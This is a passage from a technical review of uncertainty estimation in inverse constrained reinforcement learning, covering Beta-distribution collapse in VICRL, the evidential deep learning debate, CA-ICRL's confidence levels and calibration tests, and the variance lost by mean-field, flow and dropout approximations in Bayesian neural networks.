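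A prior with α₀ above 1 stops this if the divergence applies to these pairs. The optimum is then Beta(α₀ − 1, β₀), a proper distribution. If the divergence covers only the expert data, nothing counteracts the nominal term, so no prior helps. The table gives the mean feasibility at the optimum for several priors, with the standard deviation in brackets, when the divergence covers both data sets.

| Prior | Only the expert visits | Both visit equally often | Only the learner visits |
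|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.67 (0.24) | 0.50 (0.29) | collapses to 0 (0) |
| Beta(1.1,1) | 0.68 (0.23) | 0.52 (0.28) | 0.09 (0.20) |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.75 (0.19) | 0.67 (0.24) | 0.50 (0.29) |
| Beta(10,1) | 0.92 (0.08) | 0.91 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.09) |

In the last row, the confident prior Beta(10,1) gives high feasibility to places the expert visits, but almost the same feasibility to places the learner keeps visiting and the expert never does. No number of visits changes this, because m has also dropped out. A prior just above 1 lets the method learn a constraint but leaves it close to collapse.

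Part of the collapse comes from holding the nominal trajectories fixed. In the earlier example, the expert takes a route of reward 1 instead of one of reward 2. If the expert's route is fully allowed, each demonstration has likelihood 1/(1 + eφ), where φ is the feasibility of the avoided route. This likelihood never exceeds 1, which limits the gain from lowering φ. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior has mean 0.21 and standard deviation 0.22 after three demonstrations, and both are about 0.004 after a hundred. The exact posterior therefore approaches "forbidden" only as fast as the demonstrations justify. If the avoided route has reward −3 instead, three demonstrations leave the mean at 0.50 and the standard deviation at 0.29. The fixed-sample objective pushes the feasibility of both routes towards zero if an early, clumsy policy visits them.

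In actual training, α stops being pushed down once the policy stays away from the region. How far it has fallen by then depends on the learning rate and the number of gradient steps between policy updates, so the width of the Beta depends on the training schedule as much as on the evidence.

A different loss would avoid the problem. A classifier such as BC2L labels a nominal visit "infeasible", which in Beta form would contribute E_q[log(1 − φ)] in place of −E_q[log φ]. The optimum would then be Beta(α₀, β₀ + 1). With a uniform prior, its mean would be 0.33 and its standard deviation 0.24, however often the learner visits.

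Forcing both parameters above 1 is a weaker remedy. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, does this in its classifiers by setting each parameter to an exponential plus 1. In VICRL, with a uniform prior, training could still narrow the distribution by raising β. The objective for Beta(1, β) is 1.00 at β = 1, 1.53 at β = 10 and approaches 1.58 as β goes to infinity. The gains soon become so small that training would probably end before the spread vanished, but the objective still rises as the distribution narrows.

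### Where nobody went

For pairs that appear in neither data set, n, m and k are all zero, so not even the prior acts on α and β, and the network extrapolates their values.

With rectified linear hidden units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, this extrapolation usually drives the variance toward zero far from the data. Such a network is piecewise linear, so along any straight line away from the data its two raw outputs eventually become straight lines too. If both rise, softplus leaves them nearly unchanged, so the concentration grows in proportion to distance and the variance shrinks. For example, Beta(10,5), with standard deviation 0.12, becomes Beta(100,50), with standard deviation 0.04, at about ten times the distance. If one output rises and the other falls, the mean goes to 0 or 1 and the variance goes to zero. If both fall, the concentration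 goes to zero, but the parameter that falls more slowly comes to dominate, so the mean again goes to 0 or 1 and the variance to zero. The exceptions are special cases, such as flat lines or two outputs that fall at exactly the same rate.

This describes the limit of long distances from the data, but a robot's joints have a limited range, and close to the data the width can change in any way. With saturating units such as tanh, the distribution levels off to a fixed one, which need not resemble the prior. In both cases, the objective does not favour a wide distribution where there are no demonstrations.

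One remedy is to evaluate the divergence at points chosen away from the data. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which infers rewards instead of constraints, places a Gaussian process prior over the reward function, so that nearby states have related rewards. It approximates the divergence between the posterior and prior over functions on a countable set of points. That set could in principle include undemonstrated states, although covering the space of the ant robot's 113 observed quantities would be difficult.

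### What a separate distribution for each step loses

Even with the right width at every pair, separate Betas could not represent the dependence between pairs that demonstrations imply. If a faultless expert avoids the tempting route with two stretches, A and B, three equally likely cases remain (A alone is forbidden, B alone, or both), so each stretch is allowed with probability 1/3. Multiplying these marginal probabilities gives a 1/9 chance that both stretches are allowed, but the demonstrations rule out that case.

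The error grows when constraints are rare and paths are long. With 100 stretches, each with a prior probability of 0.001 of being forbidden, the exact posterior gives an open path zero probability. The product of marginals gives it a probability of 0.35, so a planner that sampled one set of constraints from this product would treat the avoided route as open about a third of the time.

Variational inference does not return the marginals. Its divergence is infinite for any q that gives probability to an impossible case, so an independent q has to make one stretch certainly forbidden. The best such q sets the probability that A is forbidden to 1 and leaves B at 0.5, or the other way round, depending on where training starts. VICRL's objective with fixed nominal samples instead pushes A and B down equally, towards both being forbidden, a case with an exact probability of 1/3.

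Independence also changes the spread of a trajectory's total cost. Suppose each of 100 steps has a cost with standard deviation 0.1. If the draws are independent, as they are when VICRL samples each pair separately, the errors largely cancel and the total has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. If one unknown fact determines the cost of every step, such as whether a lane is closed, the costs rise and fall together and the standard deviation is 100 × 0.1 = 10. Real constraints fall between these two cases, usually nearer the second, because neighbouring states tend to be allowed or forbidden together.

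The difference matters most for rare bad outcomes. If each of 100 steps has a cost distributed as Beta(1,9), with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.09, the expected total is 10. If the steps share one draw, the total exceeds 20 with probability 0.13. If the draws are independent, 20 is about 11 standard deviations above the mean, and the total practically never exceeds it. A safety margin calculated by assuming independence would be far too small if the steps share a draw.

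Papadimitriou and colleagues' sampler avoids this problem because each sample is a complete constraint and keeps the relations between cells. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead avoids it by fitting one Beta to the feasibility of a whole trajectory.

### The same dispute over image classifiers

Researchers in image classification have argued for longer about networks that output the parameters of a Beta or Dirichlet distribution, starting with two proposals from 2018. Malinin and Gales's prior networks learn to output a sharp Dirichlet over the class probabilities for familiar images and a flat one for unfamiliar images. The designer must supply the unfamiliar images during training. Sensoy and colleagues' evidential deep learning doesn't need them. It combines a prediction loss, averaged over the Dirichlet, with a penalty for departing from the flat distribution.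 Much of the appeal of both methods is that they need only one pass through one network, whereas ensembles and samplers need many passes.

The first systematic criticism came from Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They begin with a coin of unknown bias. The prediction loss alone is lowest when the distribution puts all its mass on the observed frequency of heads, so its variance is zero after only ten tosses. The penalty prevents this, but it adds one prior per training example, so the prior's influence doesn't fade as the data grow. This causes the Beta(2,1) result above.

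Their simulation is weaker support than their argument. They measured the spread of the best distribution for a fair coin on a scale from 0 (a single point) to 9.97 (completely flat). Without a penalty, the spread was 0 at every sample size. With a penalty weight of 1, it fell from 9.6 at 10 tosses to 3.2 at 100,000, which is what a single penalty for the whole data set produces. One penalty per toss would have left the distribution almost flat at every sample size.

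Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in two of the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. After correction, one of the theorems fails. Shen and colleagues replace them with a stronger result. For a broad class of these methods, the network with the lowest loss outputs

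Dir(α₀ + η(x)/λ),

where η(x) is the vector of true class probabilities for input x and λ is the weight of the penalty. The number of training examples does not appear. VICRL's demonstrated pairs are the special case with two classes, λ = 1 and every label "feasible", which gives Beta(α₀ + 1, β₀) again. The formula also gives λ a plain meaning: 1/λ is the number of observations that the network claims to have made. Setting λ = 0.01 under a uniform prior would produce Beta(101,1) from a single visit.

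The theorem assumes an ideal network with unlimited data, so Shen and colleagues also trained real networks on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy on held-out images rose, but the epistemic uncertainty barely changed. They also explain why these methods detect unfamiliar images well. In their tests on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, detection always improved as λ decreased from 0.1 to 0.0001. They conclude that the sum of the Dirichlet parameters works as a familiarity score, which is high for inputs like the training data, and that the Dirichlet adds no statistical meaning to it.

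A familiarity score could still be useful to a robot, but the evidence from images transfers poorly because a photograph of a house number looks nothing like one of a frog, while the state of a running robot just past its forbidden line may differ from a demonstrated state in only one of 18 coordinates.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to this section's question in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They trained a small network on inputs between 0 and 0.5 to output a Beta distribution over the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, then examined its output for inputs up to 1. As a reference, they fitted an ordinary one-output network to each of 100 fresh training sets and measured how much the predictions varied. Without a penalty, the Beta was close to a single point everywhere, and its parameters were still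 growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With a penalty, the Beta was wider but still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there had been no data. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 did not change this pattern much.

Jürgens and colleagues' reference is not a Bayesian posterior, and they do not present it as the only correct measure of uncertainty. The comparison still shows that the penalty, not the data, sets the width. They describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget", a fixed total that the network distributes over its training points. This budget does not cover points outside the training data.

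### What the defenders keep

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) argues that no loss of this kind rewards a learner that sees only outcomes for reporting its own uncertainty accurately, and that learning at this level requires a prior. Shen and colleagues reply that the argument covers only one form of loss, and that a network can learn to copy a sensible target distribution if one can be constructed first. They trained several classifiers on random subsets of the data and then fitted a single Dirichlet network to their varied predictions. Its uncertainty fell as the data grew, and it was among the best at both detecting unfamiliar images and flagging wrong answers. The method requires training all those classifiers, and in ICRL each one would also need its own policy-learning run unless they shared nominal trajectories.

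Another defence is to repair the objective. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and Du (2026) argue that the usual penalty lets the evidence for the correct class grow too strong. They derive an evidence lower bound that restrains it, and prove that adding 1 to the evidence to get each Dirichlet parameter minimizes a bound on generalization error. Their objective deals with collapse, but VICRL, which also comes from an evidence lower bound, shows that such a bound does not guarantee that the evidence tracks the number of observations.

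The more modest defence is to accept the criticism and keep the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, shows that its Beta distributions can shrink to single points if the optimizer runs long enough. It therefore adds a reward for entropy, stops training early, and treats the result as a useful proxy. The amount of uncertainty is then a design choice. In *probly*, for instance, the penalty weight is 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. In the variants that Shen and colleagues' formula covers, that change alone would multiply the claimed evidence by 100.

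Recent reviews have not concluded in the method's favour. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that the learned epistemic part does not always behave like a posterior variance and may not vanish with infinite data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) adds that the posterior predictions of deep networks rarely have a Dirichlet shape.

Even if its values are inaccurate, the Beta variance could serve as a proxy for uncertainty if it were larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. VICRL's objective does not guarantee this ordering. Under a uniform prior, the standard deviation is 0.24 where only the expert went and falls towards zero where only the learner went, the reverse of what is needed. With β₀ = 1, the order is correct only if α₀ is above about 1.15 and the divergence covers the nominal trajectories. A user can easily test this by computing the standard deviation at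 expert pairs, early nominal pairs and random states, since the network outputs α and β for any pair.

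## Can a learned Beta distribution meet a chosen confidence level?

A VICRL policy responds only to the mean of each Beta distribution, so even an accurate width would not change how it behaves. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CA-ICRL, a method that also uses the width. It takes a confidence level λ from the user, say 70%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with at least that probability. It also tests whether the user has enough demonstrations.

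### A quantile instead of the mean

CA-ICRL fits one Beta distribution to the feasibility φ(τ) of a whole trajectory, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe. For a confidence level λ, the method takes the 1 − λ quantile of this distribution, φ*(τ), so that φ(τ) is at least φ*(τ) with probability λ. At λ = 70%, 30% of the distribution lies below φ*(τ). The cost is 1 − φ*(τ).

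When the second Beta parameter is 1, the quantile has a closed form. Under Beta(n, 1), the probability of a value below x is xⁿ. Setting xⁿ = 1 − λ gives φ* = (1 − λ)^(1/n), which is 0.3^(1/n) at λ = 70% and 0.1^(1/n) at λ = 90%.

| Distribution | Mean | φ* at λ = 70% | φ* at λ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Beta(11,1) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
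| Beta(101,1) | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Beta(301,1) | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

A mean can respond to the number of demonstrations, and in the table it rises with n. The paper's objection that the mean does not respond applies to VICRL, whose objective includes a divergence penalty for every data point and so keeps the width fixed as data accumulate. At λ = 70%, the quantile is below the mean by 0.20 for Beta(1,1) and 0.002 for Beta(101,1).

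The paper's impact statement reverses the direction of this margin in its example of the distance between cars. It describes the method as finding, at 90% confidence, a gap d such that the true minimum safe gap is at least d, but a cautious constraint needs the true minimum to be at most d.

### Counting demonstrations by comparison

To score a trajectory τ, the network compares it with every expert trajectory in the data. A single transformer encoder takes τ and one demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which are the demonstration's contributions to the evidence that τ is feasible and to the evidence that it is infeasible. The network sums these fractional counts over all the demonstrations. A Beta distribution's parameters minus 1 act as counts, so n full matches and no mismatches give Beta(n+1, 1). The rows of the table therefore correspond to 0, 1, 10, 100 and 300 matching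 demonstrations.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues credit this design with reducing epistemic uncertainty, because the parameters grow as demonstrations arrive. But the network sums the encoder's outputs, so the parameters grow whether or not the new demonstrations are informative. Suppose τ is unlike anything in the training data and the encoder outputs 0.5 and 0.5 for each of 100 comparisons. The result is Beta(51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.05, as if each comparison were a separate observation. With no information about τ, it should be Beta(1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.29. A wide distribution requires both outputs to be near zero, and no term in the objective pushes them there for trajectories that appear in neither the expert nor the nominal data.

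### Training through a quantile

Training maximises the usual maximum-entropy likelihood, with φ* in place of φ:

Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log φ*(τᵢ)] − N log Z(φ*).

Here β is the reward multiplier in the expert model. Subramanian and colleagues set it to 0.02, so a trajectory needs 50 more units of reward to be e times as likely.

The gradient has to pass through the quantile, which has no closed form for a general Beta distribution. The method looks the quantile up in a table with inputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. It estimates the slope with a finite difference, dividing the change in the quantile after a shift of 0.002 by 0.002. The printed formula adds the shift to the network's weights, though shifting the two Beta parameters and applying the chain rule would take less computation. The table may be too coarse for such a small shift. At Beta(10,1), raising the first parameter by 0.002 moves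 the 0.3 quantile by about 0.00002. If the table rounds quantiles to the nearest 0.001, most of the estimated slopes will be zero, with an occasional large one. This is worth checking before reusing the released code.

For the nominal term, the method reuses and reweights old trajectories as earlier neural methods do, but with φ* in place of φ. A trajectory whose φ* has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore counts a quarter as much. The method learns the policy with PPO-Lagrange, as VICRL does, and estimates the expected cost from 50 trajectories. The printed algorithm caps the expected feasibility instead of the expected cost, presumably by mistake.

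To test whether there are enough demonstrations, the user also chooses a target reward δ. With few demonstrations, φ* is low everywhere, so the constraint is tight and the policy's reward is low. If the reward is below δ, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again. More demonstrations won't help, though, if the reward is low because the true constraint puts δ out of reach or because policy training went badly.

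*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) tests for sufficiency differently. The robot uses its posterior over rewards and value at risk to compute a high-confidence bound on its own performance, and it stops asking for demonstrations when the bound is good enough.

### Results at 70% confidence

Subramanian and colleagues compared CA-ICRL with VICRL, BC2L, GACL and the point-estimate method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) on the five robot tasks and two highway tasks of the VICRL benchmark. In the robot tasks they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to every transition, about twice the level at which the methods in the benchmark paper began to perform poorly. They ran each experiment 50 times, while the benchmark paper used three to five seeds, so luck in training is a much less likely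 explanation for their results.

With λ at 70%, CA-ICRL's violation rate during training fell below 30% on every robot task except Biased Pendulum, where it was still lower than the baselines'. CA-ICRL also collected more reward than the baselines, and it kept both advantages in the test runs and on the highway tasks. Six of the 56 test-time comparisons had p-values above 0.05, five of them on Biased Pendulum.

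On Blocked Walker, with 150 demonstrations, Subramanian and colleagues tried confidence levels λ of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Both constraint violations and reward fell as λ rose. The researchers found that 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two, but a user who doesn't know the true constraint could not tune λ this way.

They then fixed λ at 80% and supplied 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. On Walker, the violation rate eventually dropped below 20% in all three cases, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. The other robot tasks mostly showed the same pattern. Biased Pendulum was again the exception, and its violations stayed high. Using 20,000 demonstrations improved results only slightly over 300. In a related run on Walker, they raised the target δ from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200, and higher targets needed more demonstrations. VICRL's feasible reward on Walker was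 93 in the original benchmark, so the two papers' Walker rewards are evidently not on the same scale.

### In what sense is it a posterior?

The likelihood depends on the Beta distribution only through φ*. Beta(1.74, 1) and Beta(78, 72) both have a 0.3 quantile of 0.50, so at λ = 70% they make the demonstrations equally probable and give the policy the same cost. Their standard deviations, however, are 0.25 and 0.04. A Bayesian would need a prior to choose between them, but the objective has no prior term in either the original paper or the survey's restatement. The uniform prior enters only through the 1 that the network adds to each count.

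The network can compensate for the confidence level in much the same way. To reach a φ* of 0.50, it can output Beta(1.74, 1) at λ = 70% or Beta(3.32, 1) at λ = 90%. A flexible enough encoder can reproduce at one level almost any feasibilities that fit the data at another. With 150 demonstrations, φ* can range from 0.002 to 0.992 at 70% and from 0.001 to 0.985 at 90%. A user who asks for more confidence could therefore get the same constraint from a different Beta distribution. With a true posterior, the user would fit the distribution first and choose the quantile afterwards.

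Why, then, did violations fall as λ rose? One possible answer lies in the limit on the counts. With 150 demonstrations the first parameter can't exceed 151, so even a trajectory that matches every demonstration has some cost:

| Confidence λ | Lowest possible trajectory cost, 150 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 0.008 |
| 90% | 0.015 |

For a near-hard constraint, the budget is also close to zero. If it is 0.01, expert-like behaviour stays within it at λ = 70% but exceeds it at 90%, and PPO-Lagrange then raises the penalty on cost until the policy becomes too cautious. The lower limit on cost would also explain the runs with more demonstrations. At λ = 80%, the lowest possible cost falls from 0.016 with 100 demonstrations to 0.005 with 300, which leaves little to gain from 20,000. This is an inference from the equations, and a run with the limit removed would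 test it. If it is right, λ controls how cautious the policy is, but there is no reason for its value to equal a probability.

### Violation rate and confidence are different probabilities

The confidence level is the probability that the learning procedure returns a strict enough constraint. Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as evidence that the constraint is strict enough 70% of the time, but that rate describes a policy rather than the learning procedure.

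Suppose all 50 runs learn a slightly loose constraint, and each policy exploits it in 25% of its trajectories. The method passes the 30% test even though no run learned a strict enough constraint. Conversely, if the added noise pushes the robot over the constraint boundary in 40% of trajectories, the method fails the test even if every run learned a strict enough constraint.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of methods that certify systems from samples, distinguishes two nested probabilities. One parameter bounds how often the solution violates a constraint, and another gives the confidence that this bound holds.

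When constraints are hard, calling the learned cost strict requires a cut-off. In the robot tasks, a trajectory's true feasibility is 0 or 1, but φ* is never exactly 0. Without a cut-off, the learned cost is therefore too low for every forbidden trajectory and high enough for every allowed one, whatever λ is.

A learned constraint can be compared either with the written rule or with the set of states from which failure is inevitable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint learning recovers the second set, which is larger than the set of states where failure has already happened. For example, a Half-Cheetah running backwards at full speed may be unable to stop before x = −3 even when it is still well short of that point. A constraint that forbids this state is stricter than the written rule but no more cautious than the physics requires.

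Even if the 70% confidence level were correct for each trajectory, it would not carry over to the trajectory the policy chooses. If φ* has an independent 30% chance of overstating the feasibility of each of ten high-reward trajectories, there is a 97% chance that it overstates at least one. A policy that maximizes reward under a cost limit will tend to find that trajectory.

A direct test would be to draw many fresh sets of demonstrations, learn a constraint from each, and count how often the learned constraint forbids everything the true one forbids. Repeating the runs with different random seeds is not enough if they all share one set of demonstrations. On a small grid, this test would take little compute.

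### The calibration test

Subramanian and colleagues also checked the learned probabilities in another way. They trained CA-ICRL (at λ = 70%) and VICRL on 150 demonstrations per robot task, then simulated 500 trajectories, half of them feasible. Each network gave every trajectory a probability of being feasible, and a value above 0.5 counted as a prediction of "feasible". They sorted the trajectories into five equal-width bins by probability and computed the expected calibration error, which sums the gaps between accuracy and average confidence in the bins, weighting each gap by the bin's share of the trajectories. For example, a bin with 200 trajectories, an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 adds 200/500 × 0.2 = 0.08.

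CA-ICRL had lower error than VICRL on four tasks and about the same error on Biased Pendulum. The paper attributes the lower error to the direct comparison with each demonstration. This is the only published comparison of the two methods' probabilities, but it doesn't test the width of the Beta distribution. The error depends on a single probability per trajectory, so a narrow Beta and a wide one can have the same error. If that probability is φ*, a low error is a little awkward, because φ* is supposed to lie below the best estimate.

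The test also pools all 500 trajectories, which can hide overconfidence on those far from any demonstration. Suppose there are 50 of these, and the network is 90% confident about them but right only half the time. They would add at most 50/500 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the calibration error, and less if the network is underconfident about other trajectories in the same bin. Reporting the error separately by distance from the nearest demonstration would show whether the network's confidence is still accurate far from its data.

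### Limits, cost and later work

The paper lists several limitations: the learned policy may still violate the true constraint, and the method needs a known reward, a simulator and experts who make no mistakes. The experiments met this last condition because the data included only trajectories that respected the constraint.

Comparing every policy trajectory with every demonstration is slow. Scoring 50 trajectories takes 15,000 comparisons with 300 demonstrations and a million with 20,000. This scoring is repeated throughout training. On a machine with two Nvidia A100 processors, the robot experiments took 80 hours on average and the highway experiments took 95.

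Later papers cite CA-ICRL more often than they test it. Zhang and colleagues group it with methods that aim to lower the risk of violations but still need online data, and they use an offline method as their main baseline. Papadopoulos and Vouros also cite it but ran VICRL in their comparison.

Other researchers have worked on its two aims separately. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) addresses the guaranteed error rate. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe. A new state counts as suspect if it is close enough to a state where the person stopped a run. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only the ranks of the scores. If 25 past scores and one new score are equally likely to come in any order, the new one is no larger than the 19th smallest past score with probability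 at least 19/26, or 73%. The alarm misses at most a chosen fraction of unsafe runs, whatever the distribution of the data. However, the method needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which expert demonstrations don't contain. Its guarantee also covers the policy that produced the runs, but an ICRL learner changes its policy at every round.

CA-ICRL's test can show that more demonstrations are needed, but not which ones to collect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) represents the constraint with a Gaussian process and selects start and goal states for new expert demonstrations to reduce the model's uncertainty.

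## How much variance do approximations over network weights lose?

VICRL and CA-ICRL train a single set of network weights, and the network outputs a Beta distribution. A Bayesian neural network instead has a distribution over the weights. Each draw from it is a complete cost network that represents one coherent constraint, so it keeps the dependence between steps that separate Beta distributions lose. To measure the uncertainty at a state, one draws perhaps 100 sets of weights and computes the spread of the resulting costs.

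Training again maximises an evidence lower bound, with a single divergence from the prior instead of VICRL's one per data point, so q can narrow as demonstrations accumulate. But q has to be simple enough to train, so it loses some of the true posterior's variance.

### Treating the weights as independent

The small cost network from the earlier example has 5,825 weights, so a Gaussian that models every correlation between them would need about 17 million numbers for its covariance. The usual choice is a factorised Gaussian, or mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent and gives each its own mean and variance.

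Training minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which is an average over draws from q. This average becomes very large if q puts draws where the posterior has almost no mass, but regions that q never reaches don't affect it. A q of the wrong shape therefore ends up inside the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior, the best factorised q gives each weight the variance it would have if all the other weights were known. If two weights have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the fit gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, a loss of 81%.

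Approximations lose more variance at some inputs than at others. Suppose a cost score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has independent weights, each with prior variance 1.9, and the demonstrations cover only the input (1, −1). The demonstrations constrain w₁ − w₂ but carry no information about w₁ + w₂. With the right amount of data, the exact posterior is the one just described.

| Input | Prior variance of f | Exact posterior | Factorised fit |
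|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), demonstrated | 3.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| (1, 1), undemonstrated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0.38 |

At the demonstrated input, the fit is nearly twice as wide as the exact posterior. At the undemonstrated input, the exact posterior still equals the prior, but the fit has a tenth of that variance. The loss of variance grows with the number of correlated weights. For ten weights with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the fit retains 11% of each weight's variance and 1.2% of the variance of their sum.

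Minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(posterior ‖ q), would preserve each weight's full variance. But this divergence is an average over the exact posterior, and if we could sample from that posterior, we would not need q.

### Losing a whole peak

If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and q matches one of them, the posterior density is half of q's wherever q has draws, so the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If the peaks are 10 standard deviations apart, the best Gaussian centred between them has a divergence of 3.3. Training therefore fits one peak, and the fitted variance is 1/26 of the exact variance.

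Many lost peaks are harmless because they differ from the retained one only in the order of the hidden units and compute the same function. Losing a peak is dangerous when it implies different constraints. If one peak closes stretch A of the avoided route and an equally probable one closes stretch B, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the cost of each stretch. A q fitted to the first peak has almost no spread for either cost and treats B as open. A policy that relies on this q will drive through B and be wrong half the time, even though the demonstrations did not favour closing A over closing B.

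### Normalizing flows as the posterior

Rezende and Mohamed proposed a more flexible q in 2015, in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*. They start with a draw z from a simple Gaussian and pass it through a chain of invertible functions f₁, …, f_K to get the weights w. The density stays exact, because each function changes it by a known factor:

log q(w) = log q₀(z) − Σₖ log |det Jₖ|,

where Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the k-th function. (Fitting a flow to the demonstrations, as a model of data, is a separate use.) In their simplest version, each function adds one bend along one direction, z + u·h(aᵀz + b), and the determinant takes only a few vector operations.

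Flows can capture correlations between weights. One linear step, w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = 0.9z₁ + 0.44z₂, reproduces the two-weight posterior and restores the missing 81% of the variance. Nonlinear steps can also bend q along a curved ridge. For the 5,825-weight network, however, each nonlinear step needs 11,651 parameters, about twice the number of weights, and a useful posterior may need many steps.

Flows can still lose peaks because the objective is unchanged. The gradient is computed from samples of q, so if every sample lands on one peak, no gradient leads towards the other. To reach it, the flow has to spread probability across the region between them, and for peaks 10 standard deviations apart, the posterior density in the middle is about 130,000 times lower than at the peaks. The bound is higher when q covers both peaks, so the difficulty is in training. A continuous invertible function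 also cannot split a single Gaussian into separate pieces, so even a flow that covers both peaks leaves a thin band of improbable networks connecting them.

### Dropout as a posterior

Dropout is a training method that switches off each hidden unit with probability p. If dropout stays on during prediction, repeated passes give different outputs, and many researchers treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. This approach is popular because it adds no parameters, and at least one constraint learner uses it.

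The Bayesian interpretation of dropout treats the random switching of units as a distribution over weights, in which a unit's outgoing weights either keep their trained values or all become zero. Training with dropout and a penalty on squared weights resembles maximising an evidence lower bound, although Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the objective is not strictly such a bound.

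The width of this distribution depends on p and the trained weights. A weight of 2 with p = 0.1 has variance 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Foong and colleagues cite Osband and colleagues' observation that duplicating the data leaves the dropout prediction unchanged, and that in linear models the uncertainty does not shrink as data accumulate unless someone changes p or the penalty. VICRL's Beta distributions have much the same defect.

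### Between two clusters of data

When demonstrations cover two separate regions, a good posterior over the cost function should be narrow in both and wider in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units often cannot represent this pattern with factorised weights or dropout.

With the first layer fixed, the output is a weighted sum of hidden units, each equal to max(0, aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ is linear in x. If the output weights wᵢ are independent, the variance of the sum is

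Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + constant.

Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so their sum is convex and cannot peak between two points. Correlated weights would add terms that can be negative, which could produce such a peak. With dropout in every layer except the input, the sum is the whole variance, so the variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of the variances at the ends. Factorised Gaussians also make the first-layer weights random, and the result is weaker and holds only on certain lines. On a line through the origin, for example, the variance at a point nearer the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends.

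These proofs concern the form of q, so they hold for any prior, likelihood or optimiser, and they also apply to constraint learning. Suppose a sigmoid converts the network's output into a feasibility between 0 and 1, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.5 at two demonstrated states on opposite sides of the origin. Halfway between them, however little is known about that region, the output's standard deviation is at most 0.71. Because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, the feasibility's standard deviation there is at most 0.18, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution on [0, 1].

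Foong and colleagues checked whether the exact posterior is wider in the gap between clusters of data. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-guided sampler, and a Gaussian process, which is the exact limit of a Bayesian neural network as its layers widen. On two clusters of points in the plane, both methods gave almost the same result, with markedly more uncertainty in the gap than at the data. The factorised and dropout fits were as narrow in the gap as at the data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same failure for factorised weights, and much better results from a linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one peak of the posterior using the curvature there. It also warns that the standard regression benchmarks barely test for this problem. The usual constraint-learning scores evaluate only the policy and are no better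 at detecting it.

### Does a deeper network recover the variance?

With two hidden layers, the proof no longer applies. Foong and colleagues show that a wide enough two-layer network with factorised weights or dropout can match any continuous mean and variance function. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that depth makes complicated weight distributions unnecessary, because multiplying layers creates correlations. For example, if a, b and c are independent weights with mean 1, and a has variance 1 while b and c have variance 1/18, then the products ab and ac have a correlation of 0.9, because they share a.

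Their most direct evidence comes from networks of about 1,000 weights trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They sampled around one peak of the exact posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then fitted one Gaussian with correlations between weights and one without. Ignoring correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but barely affected it in deeper ones. On ImageNet, a large image collection, factorised methods, which ignore correlations, were about as accurate as methods that include them.

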